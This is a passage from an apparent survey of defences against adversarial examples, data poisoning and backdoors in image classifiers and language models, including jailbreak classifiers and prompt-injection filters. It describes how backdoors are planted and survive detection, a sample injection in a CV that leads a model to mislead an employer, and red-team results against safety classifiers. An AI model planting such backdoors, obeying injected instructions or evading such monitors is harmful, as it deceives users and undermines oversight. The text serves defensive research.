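This is some of the most direct evidence that hardening and detection can support each other. However, the false positive rate does not include the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

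### A reject class with a proof

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) add a "reject" label to a classifier and train it so that its robustness can be proved. They use interval bound propagation, which passes a range instead of a single number through each layer. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges at the last layer contain every output that a change within the budget can produce.

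Ordinarily the proof succeeds if the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout these ranges. With a reject label, the network only has to satisfy

max( score of correct label, score of "reject" ) ≥ score of k

for every wrong label k and every point in the ranges. "Truck" may overtake "ship" at some points, as long as "reject" is at least as high there. The training loss has three parts, as Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, explain. One rewards correct labels on clean pictures, another rewards correct labels under attack, and the last accepts either the correct label or a rejection under attack.

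The ranges are often too wide. If two neurons both output the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but if that pixel can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the method gives the difference a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width grows with each layer, so the proof fails for many pictures whose classification no attack could change.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified 36.4% robust accuracy with detection. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) had reported a certified 32.0% using the same kind of bounds without a reject label. The trade-off is that the network with detection has a clean accuracy of only 44.4%. At 16/255 it labels only 33.6% of clean pictures correctly, but the proof covers nearly all of those.

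Tramèr compared these results with the best certified classifier of the time, which had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255. The theorem therefore implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' fast detector reaches 37% at that distance, by Tramèr's rounding. At 16/255 their detector has 32%, compared with the classifier's 33% at 8/255. In both cases the option to reject roughly doubled the distance at about the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts, though two pairs of figures are limited evidence.

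Baharlouei and colleagues later used several reject labels, because one may not capture every kind of attack. With ten, most went unused and the network performed worse than with one. After they added a penalty for unused reject labels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than five percentage points higher than with a single reject label.

### Certificates for patches

An attacker who sticks a patch on a sign can change the covered pixels completely, so a limit on the total size of the change is of little use. Proofs for patches use masks instead. The defender chooses a set of masks such that any patch of the declared size fits entirely under at least one of them, then classifies the picture once with each mask applied. If any of these labels differs from the label of the unmasked picture, the system gives a warning.

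Suppose a clean stop sign gets the label "stop" under every mask. An attacker adds a patch that makes the system label the full picture "speed limit". One of the masks hides the whole patch. The picture under that mask is identical to the clean sign under the same mask, so it still gets the label "stop". This differs from the label for the full picture, so the system raises a warning. The proof holds for any patch of that size in any position and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

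This kind of detector can't identify the correct label, and an attacker can easily trigger a warning. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by comparing two methods that try to recover the correct label. One checks whether the classifier gives the same label to copies of the picture that each have two masks. The other has the classifier label small pieces of the picture and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most two pieces, a 5–0 vote can fall only to 3–2, so the patch can't change the winning label.

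CrossCert returns the label from the masking method and warns if the voting method disagrees. If one method provably keeps the correct label, any patch that fools the other triggers a warning. If both provably keep it, a patch can neither change the answer nor trigger a warning. Zhou and colleagues call this second guarantee unwavering certification, and it directly protects against attackers who provoke rejections.

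On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the picture (about 32 by 32 pixels), CrossCert labels 81.8% of clean pictures correctly. It certifies detection for 63.2% of all pictures and provides the unwavering guarantee for 39.5%. ViP, which offers only detection, certifies 74.0%.

These methods do not certify pictures that the classifier gets wrong or labels inconsistently under the masks. A system might mislabel a warning sign but flag it, and an attacker could then add a patch that stops the system from flagging it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, found that attackers could turn most pictures without a certificate into undetected attacks. Their method, HiCert, also warns when any masked copy gets a low-confidence label. It can therefore certify a picture if every masked copy gets either the correct label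 or a low-confidence one, because the copy that hides the patch will trigger a warning in either case.

At the same patch size, the gap between clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet is 0.1 percentage points for HiCert and 9.1 for ViP. Some of HiCert's extra safety comes from extra warnings, because it can certify a picture that it also flags when clean. The small gap therefore doesn't mean that HiCert answers nearly every clean picture.

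### Outside the declared budget

Every certificate applies to one kind of change. The patch proofs don't cover two patches or a faint change to the whole picture. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method with a limit on how much each pixel could change, and at a limit of 2/255 it rejected 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Their certificate covers only changes of label, so if the classifier already mislabels a clean picture with a large margin, the attacker can submit that picture unchanged.

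The most serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who exceeds the budget. In the example with L = 1 and ε = 0.3, suppose an attacker alters the clean picture that has a margin of 0.30. If the scores change as fast as L allows, a change slightly longer than 0.51 can give a wrong label a margin above 0.42. The detector then accepts the picture as clean because its margin is large, and the operator gets no sign that the attacker exceeded the budget. Declaring a larger budget would cover this attack, but on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejects 99.7% of clean pictures at a budget of 1.0.

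## Manipulated training data and hidden backdoors

The defences so far deal with an attacker who changes inputs after training. An attacker who can alter the training data, or who supplies the finished model, can plant a backdoor. They can later activate it with a trigger that no perturbation budget covers, such as a sticker on a road sign. Accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because the model still labels clean inputs correctly. Hardening helps only if the trigger fits within the budget, and a trigger that gives a single pixel an arbitrary colour exceeds a limit of 8/255.

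A defender who controls the training can try to detect and filter out poisoned examples, or to train the model in a way that tolerates the ones that remain.

### Filtering out poisoned examples

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied poisoning with mislabelled pictures that carried a small mark. In their main experiments, they added 250 of these to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures with one label. The network then gave that label to between 74% and 99.8% of marked test pictures, while its accuracy on unmarked pictures stayed above 92%.

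A network that has learned the backdoor relies on the mark, so the mark shifts the features of all the poisoned pictures in roughly the same direction. The filter looks for this shift:

1. Train a network on the whole set, including any poison.
2. For each label, take the features of its pictures from a late layer and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Score each picture by the square of its component along v.
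5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures expected.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose a label has 4,500 clean pictures whose features average 0 along v, and 500 poisoned ones whose features average 10. The overall mean is 1, so a typical clean picture scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and a typical poisoned one scores (10 − 1)² = 81. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the distance between their means is at least √(6/p) standard deviations, where p is the poisoned share. This condition is harder to meet when p is smaller, since the required distance is 7.7 standard deviations when p is 10% and 24.5 when p is 1%.

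In the experiments with 250 poisoned pictures, the filter left between 0 and 57 of them, too few to plant the backdoor again. After retraining, the network gave marked pictures the attacker's label less than one percentage point more often than a network trained only on clean data did.

The filter removes mostly clean pictures. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned pictures removes 375 from each of the ten labels, because any label could be the target. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed pictures are therefore clean. A detector with so many false alarms would be unusable on live inputs, but losing some clean training pictures barely affected accuracy.

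The filter needs a rough upper limit on how much of the training data is poisoned. It also relies on the network's features, and failed when applied to raw pixels. It still worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one label to make the clean pictures more varied. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the filter to models that process program code.

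### Training on partitions and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of poisoned examples without trying to detect them. It divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any other to a different part. Each added or removed example therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

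Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "ship", 12 for "truck" and 8 for other labels. At worst, one poisoned example turns a "ship" vote into a "truck" vote, which reduces the lead of 18 by 2. Eight poisoned examples make the count 22 to 20, and nine make it 21 to 21. The system breaks ties by a fixed order of labels, so "ship" withstands nine poisoned examples if it comes before "truck" in that order, and eight otherwise. In general, the label withstands

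ρ = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

added or removed examples. Here n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for its closest rival, t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

This is a certificate with a budget counted in training examples. The defender can compute it from the possibly poisoned set, without knowing which examples are clean. The drawback is that each classifier trains on little data. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, each gets about 1,000 pictures, and the vote is only 70.2% accurate on clean pictures. For half of the test pictures, the vote is correct and provably stays so after up to nine insertions or deletions of training examples. With 250 parts, accuracy falls to 55.7% and the number of changes withstood falls to five. MNIST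 is easier, and with 1,200 parts the vote is 95.9% accurate and withstands 448 changes.

The certificate is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn features from all the pictures and use only its own part's labels. On CIFAR-10, the certificate covers up to 392 changed labels for half of the test pictures, with 89.0% clean accuracy.

Voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't fool a cleanly trained system, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The certificate guarantees only that a picture with a trigger gets the same label as it would without poisoned training data. A later version, Finite Aggregation (2022), improves the guarantee by using each training example in several classifiers. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods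 come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and the classifiers need as little data as possible to learn.

A vote can tolerate poisoned examples that a filter misses. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, the filter missed 7 of the 500 poisoned pictures. A label guaranteed to withstand nine changes to the training data would be the same without those seven, but that guarantee would not cover 57.

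### Recognising a trigger in an input

A company that buys a finished model often can't inspect the training data, but it can examine each input. STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), flags an input if its label survives even drastic changes, whereas detectors such as feature squeezing flag an input if a modest change alters its label. STRIP blends the input with each of a set of other pictures, and the model labels each blend. A clean picture of an 8 blended with a 3 or a 5 usually gets an uncertain prediction, but an input with a trigger that works on any picture still gets the attacker's label with high confidence.

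The score is the average entropy of the model's answers:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i for blend n. A blend with two labels at 50% each contributes 1 bit, while one with 99.9% for a single label and 0.1% for another contributes about 0.01. The system flags inputs with low scores and sets its threshold from clean pictures.

With 100 blends, STRIP detected every triggered picture in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, at false positive rates of 0.5% to 2%. On MNIST with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, but they still more than doubled the processing time per picture.

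STRIP relies on the trigger overriding whatever the defender blends into the input. Gao and colleagues also tested a backdoor that worked only on pictures of certain classes. They acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against it unless the defender already has examples containing the trigger.

### Correcting an input that the system can't reject

*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes FIRE, a method that tries to recover the correct label of a flagged input by removing the trigger's effect from the model's features. The method assumes that in at least one layer, the trigger shifts the features of every picture by about the same amount.

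The defender first computes the mean features of about 100 clean pictures. A separate detector flags suspicious inputs, and FIRE also makes a blurred, recoloured copy of each one, because such changes tend to weaken the trigger more than the real content. It then estimates the shift as

b = ½ (μ_flagged − μ_clean) + ½ (μ_flagged − μ_copies)

where each μ is a mean feature list. FIRE subtracts b from the input's features and runs the rest of the network. It tries the layers in order and returns the first label that differs from the original.

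The estimate improves as more flagged inputs arrive. Across seven attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, average accuracy on triggered pictures was 21.8% for the first flagged input and 72.8% for the tenth. Without a defence, it was at most 5.3%. The first result matters most for a car, which may meet only one sign with a sticker. FIRE took 12 to 17 milliseconds per picture on this network, compared with about 1.4 seconds for ZIP, a purification method that uses a diffusion model.

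False alarms are another risk because FIRE, like Morimoto and colleagues' correction method, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When a fifth of the flagged inputs were clean, accuracy on the tenth triggered picture fell only to 68.5%, but Ahlers and colleagues don't report what happened to the clean inputs.

### Backdoors that survived repair and detection

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested defences on ImageNet against two backdoors based on patterns that already occur in ordinary pictures. One uses the picture's overall, low-frequency structure, and the other uses a small region. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded despite each defence. The first five defences repair the model, and the last two try to detect and block attacks.

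| Defence | Low-frequency, ResNet-50 | Small region, ResNet-50 | Low-frequency, ResNet-18 | Small region, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 99.8 | 35.2 | 3.0 | 21.6 |
| Fine-pruning | 100.0 | 43.6 | 97.3 | 50.8 |
| SAU | 100.0 | 99.8 | 65.7 | 95.5 |
| CLP | 99.9 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| OTBR | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| STRIP | 38.4 | 83.1 | 95.8 | 82.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 100.0 | 99.2 | 93.0 | 94.0 |

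CLP, which is based on how quickly each channel's output can change, removed the small-region backdoor from both networks. Fine-tuning nearly removed the low-frequency backdoor from the smaller network, but clean accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%. No defence worked in all four cases, and a defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present can't tell which defence to choose.

The detectors also did badly against an old and simple patch trigger. On ResNet-50, 95.0% of those attacks still succeeded against STRIP and 83.3% against spectral signatures. The detectors' near-perfect results on small images evidently don't carry over to ImageNet, even against an old attack.

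Another common repair is distillation, in which a new model learns from the old one's outputs on clean pictures. The new model isn't trained on the trigger, so it shouldn't learn the backdoor. Distillation cut the success rates of four older backdoors from at least 96% to below 1%. The new backdoors still succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, because ordinary pictures contain enough of the pattern for the new model to learn it. Leaving the attacker's target class out of the distillation data reduced their success rate to zero.

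### Clean data can make poison stronger

A defender might test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it and checking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can fail. The researchers further trained a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers, which a copy of the model had produced after being told to answer only in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists whose requests didn't include the name, the model answered in German to 72.0% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

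They found the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it to label certain digits with a white patch as "7", then tested the patch on digits they had never poisoned. The patch worked on 9.8% of those after training with 500 poisoned digits, and on 60.5% when 9,000 clean digits were added.

Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can attribute the behaviour to the task and learn little about the trigger. Clean examples of the same task rule this out. They express the idea in a simple regression model, which predicts a strength between 0 and 1 for the backdoor:

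L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training is biased against attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

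Filtering remains useful, because L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is. If a filter leaves 57 poisoned examples, L is at most 0.04 with the same constants. Partition voting also keeps its guarantee, since the proof depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on how they interact with clean ones. Judging a batch on its own, however, fails. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested, so standardising details that reveal where data came from might help, although Clarke and colleagues haven't tested it as a defence. Their language-model experiments covered only further training of two small models, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs when developers train a large model from scratch.

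### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Some backdoors can't be found by any practical inspection of the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Both rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve with any feasible amount of computing.

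The first result covers a defender who can only query the model. A malicious developer can add a backdoor to any model so that the defender can't feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. The second result covers a defender who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain training methods based on random features. The developer can follow the prescribed method and data and add the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers.

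These proofs are about finding a backdoor by examining the model. They don't rule out making the backdoor harmless or recognising a trigger in an input, though recognising triggers has its own limits.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that does not check whether a model has a backdoor, and compares it to washing your hands without checking for germs. The defender needs to know something about the true answers, for example that they are close to a linear function of the input. The model must also be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check on a random sample.

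Suppose the true function is h(a, b) = 3a + 2b + 1. For the input (2, 1), the correct answer is 9, but the attacker has altered the model to return 50.

1. Choose a random line through the input, and two random points on it, say (3, 3) and (4, 5).
2. Ask the model for its answers at those points. They are 16 and 23.
3. Extend the line back to the input. The answer rises by 7 per step, so it must be 16 − 7 = 9.
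4. Repeat with other lines and take the median.

The attacker controls the answer at (2, 1), but the defender never asks for it. An altered answer at a random point would spoil the estimate from that pair, so the defender takes the median across pairs. If the model is wrong on 5% of random inputs, each pair has at most a 10% chance of including a wrong answer. With 15 pairs, at least eight would have to be bad to spoil the median, which has a probability of at most about 1 in 30,000.

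Each point chosen on the line, taken alone, has to look like a random draw from all possible inputs. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in ten dimensions and the attacked input is at the centre. Only one in 1,024 random inputs lies within half the radius of the centre, so an attacker could corrupt that whole region with almost no loss of accuracy. If a defender chose points evenly along a line from the centre to the edge, half of them would fall in that region. Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness because it queries only points near the input, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer.

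Small errors grow when the defender extends the line. If the model had answered 16.1 and 22.8, the estimate would be 9.4. With n input values, the error can grow by a factor proportional to n, though an improved version reduces this if the noise in the true answers is harmless. The basic method needs no labelled examples, and its number of queries does not depend on n. Learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n.

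Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials and to some functions of yes/no inputs, including shallow decision trees. However, a photograph's label is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and nobody has yet shown that image classification has a structure the method could use. Their results show that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed, but do not provide a tool for today's networks.

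### When a defence exists

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study which classes of functions a defender can protect against backdoors. In their game, the attacker picks an original function with yes/no answers from a known class. The trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction s of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function and a random input or the altered function and the trigger, and has to tell which.

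A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost always if and only if s is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The defender's strategy explains this condition. The defender takes m random inputs labeled by the suspect function, learns from them to predict the label of the given input, and compares this prediction with the function's answer. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, the prediction is wrong at most about 1% of the time. If s is one in a million, the sample has only about a 1% chance of including an altered label. But if s is one in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten altered labels, and the defender would learn too little from a sample small enough to avoid them. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote makes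 the result more reliable.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead let the attacker choose the input but assume that the attacker can't influence the true answers.

When computing is limited, a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that it can efficiently learn. The reverse is false, and decision trees show how defending can be easier than learning from scratch. When inputs are uniformly random, Christiano and colleagues' defence for trees of moderate size takes no longer than running the tree once. A tree asks a series of yes/no questions, and only about one random input in a million reaches a given answer 20 questions deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers therefore has to hide the change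 behind many questions, so the defender can detect the trigger by its unusually long path through the tree.

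## Detectors and hardening in language models

Most defences for classifiers assume a perturbation budget and a fixed set of labels, one of which is correct. A language model writes text in reply to a prompt, so neither assumption holds. Developers still build detectors and harden models, but they have to measure success in other ways.

### What changes with text

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between two prompts. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. An attacker who may type anything also has no original prompt to stay close to. Testers therefore usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, or the time, money or number of queries needed for a successful attack. They seldom report robust accuracy for a given ε.

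Judging the output is also harder than checking whether a label is right, because an answer about a dangerous chemical can be vague, mistaken or detailed enough to be useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade each answer against a list of facts that an unprotected model typically supplied. In their main test, they counted an attack on a question as successful if the answer scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

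Two kinds of attack concern developers most. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party places an instruction in data that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's CV. The CV contains an instruction to call the candidate the best fit for the position, and a model that obeys it misleads the employer.

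The correct response to a jailbreak is a refusal, so a detector that blocks the answer fully mitigates the attack. But when an employer asks a model to summarize a CV that contains a prompt injection, the employer still needs the summary. Rejecting the CV protects the employer but leaves the task undone.

### A detector trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their Constitutional Classifiers are language models that they fine-tuned as detectors. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer while the protected model is writing it. They trained them as follows:

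1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a model without safety training write requests of each kind, and answers to them.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Add attacks that another model generates, and a large pool of harmless conversations.
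5. Fine-tune the two classifiers to tell the restricted examples from the permitted ones.

When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new data. The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system cuts off the answer if the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for the classifier to check the whole text.

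The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores retries, so it overstates the protection.

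Anthropic tested a first version with a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When the graders required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real service.

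Sharma and colleagues then built a second version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. On jailbreaks absent from the training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the system took 23.7% more compute. They tested this version only with automated attacks, so the red team's results do not apply to it.

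### Probes first, a classifier second

Each of those classifiers judged only part of the conversation, and testers later found attacks that exploited this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older design, so they looked for a way to avoid running it on every exchange.

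One defense is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user, so the first stage can flag far more exchanges than a detector that blocks every exchange it flags.

The first stage in the final system is a linear probe, which computes

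p = σ(v·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, the numbers that the protected model computes in all its layers for the current token. Training sets the weights v and the constant b, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability of harm. Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to an image classifier in much the same way, but theirs was a small network that took its input from a single layer. The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute ψ anyway. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 values each, it adds about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

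Training the probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probability for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer, and then weight the loss at each position t by

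w_t = exp(z_t) / Σₛ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score before σ converts it. If an answer scores −3 at one position and +2 at another, the second gets 99% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, any high score gets a large weight and a large penalty, which suits a system where a single alarm ends the answer.

### Why different mistakes are useful

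Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, setting each detector's threshold to reject 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because their scores on the same attacks were more alike.

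The final system adds the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the system refuses any input with a total above 0, it refuses an attack that scores −1 with the classifier and +4 with the probe, because 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.75. The classifier alone would have let this attack through. A harmless question that scores +1 with the probe and −3 with the classifier gets a total of −0.8, so the system answers it. If both detectors always gave the same score, the total would equal that score, and using both would be no better than using one.

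However, the classifier saw only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe passed on, so it can't catch an attack that the probe scores too low. Cryptographers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, filters that run much faster than the model they protect must miss some harmful prompts.

The table compares four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

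| Design | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious flaws found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

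The final system needs about one fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. If the older design added about a quarter to the computing needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the new one adds roughly 1%. Part of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The red team spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. At the older design's rate of flaws, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, but would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounties between tests. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

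Attackers who evade detection may also get worse answers from the model. Under two of the attacks that worked against the older design, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the score less.

### Hardening the model itself

Developers also train the protected model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, but this training is weak on its own. In Sharma and colleagues' automated test, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model that had been trained this way. On a sample of the red team's prompts, the training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, and adding the two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low probably because the participants had altered their requests so much to get past the classifiers.

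Adversarial training for images uses attacks that change the image by no more than a stated amount. For language models, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can list in advance all the ways to disguise a request. Developers train against the attacks they know while attackers look for new ones.

One response is to alter the model's activations instead of the prompt. Casper and Mindermann list changes to the training method among the ways to improve robustness, and latent adversarial training is one such change:

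min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ]

Here h(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, δ is the change to it, and y is the response the developer wants, such as a refusal. Because activations are real numbers, the developer can again measure the size of a change and use gradients to search for harmful ones, without having to find the wording of an attack. However, no one knows which values of δ a real prompt can produce, so training may guard against changes that no prompt could cause and miss larger ones that some prompt can.

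### More reasoning before the answer

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the operator can let them continue for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained injected instructions.

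In many of Zaremba and colleagues' tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although the model had not been trained on the attacks or given information about them. More reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training often lowers it, so the drawbacks are mainly extra computation and delay. In a few settings, the first increases in reasoning helped the attacker, because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction.

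The gains were largest where the rules were clear. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case, but it can't fill in what the developers left vague. When it was unclear whether a request broke a safety policy, attackers often found a wording that could be answered without clearly violating the policy, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop them. Human graders also disagreed about many of these cases.

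Later work found further limits to this result. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but only when attackers could not see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. Extra reasoning is therefore better suited to extending other kinds of hardening than to replacing them.

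### Removing the instruction and finishing the task

Wang and colleagues' DataFilter is a small language model that reads untrusted data before the main model does. It deletes injected instructions and passes on the rest. The main model needs no changes, so companies can use the filter with models whose weights they can't access.

The filter can't simply delete every command, because an email headed "TODOs for the week" consists of commands that the user may want summarised. An early version that did not see the user's request blocked every attack in one test but also deleted useful content. The final version reads the request along with the data and learns to lower

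L = −log p( clean data | request, data )

Wang and colleagues built the training set from 19,000 ordinary tasks that came with data. They kept one untouched copy of each and made three more in which they inserted a different task somewhere in the data. The correct output was always the data without the insertion. They also cut some of the texts short, because early versions of the filter tended to invent an ending after removing an injection.

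The table shows results for GPT-4o working as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. PromptGuard and DataSentinel are detectors, while Tool Filter limits the agent's permissions. The second column gives the success rate of the best of four fixed attacks on each defence. The last column gives the tasks completed under the attack that worked best on the undefended agent.

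| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 45.8% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 71.1% | 38.7% |
| DataSentinel | 36.7% | 36.6% | 41.9% |
| Tool Filter | 6.9% | 68.0% | 65.9% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% | 72.4% |

The two detectors performed poorly on every measure. DataSentinel raised so many false alarms that the agent finished fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defence, and more than a third of the attacks still worked. DataFilter reduced the agent's usefulness by two percentage points, and the agent still completed most of its tasks under attack. The filter raised the cost of a task by 1.0% to 3.7% and the time by 4.0% to 17.5%, or about half a second.

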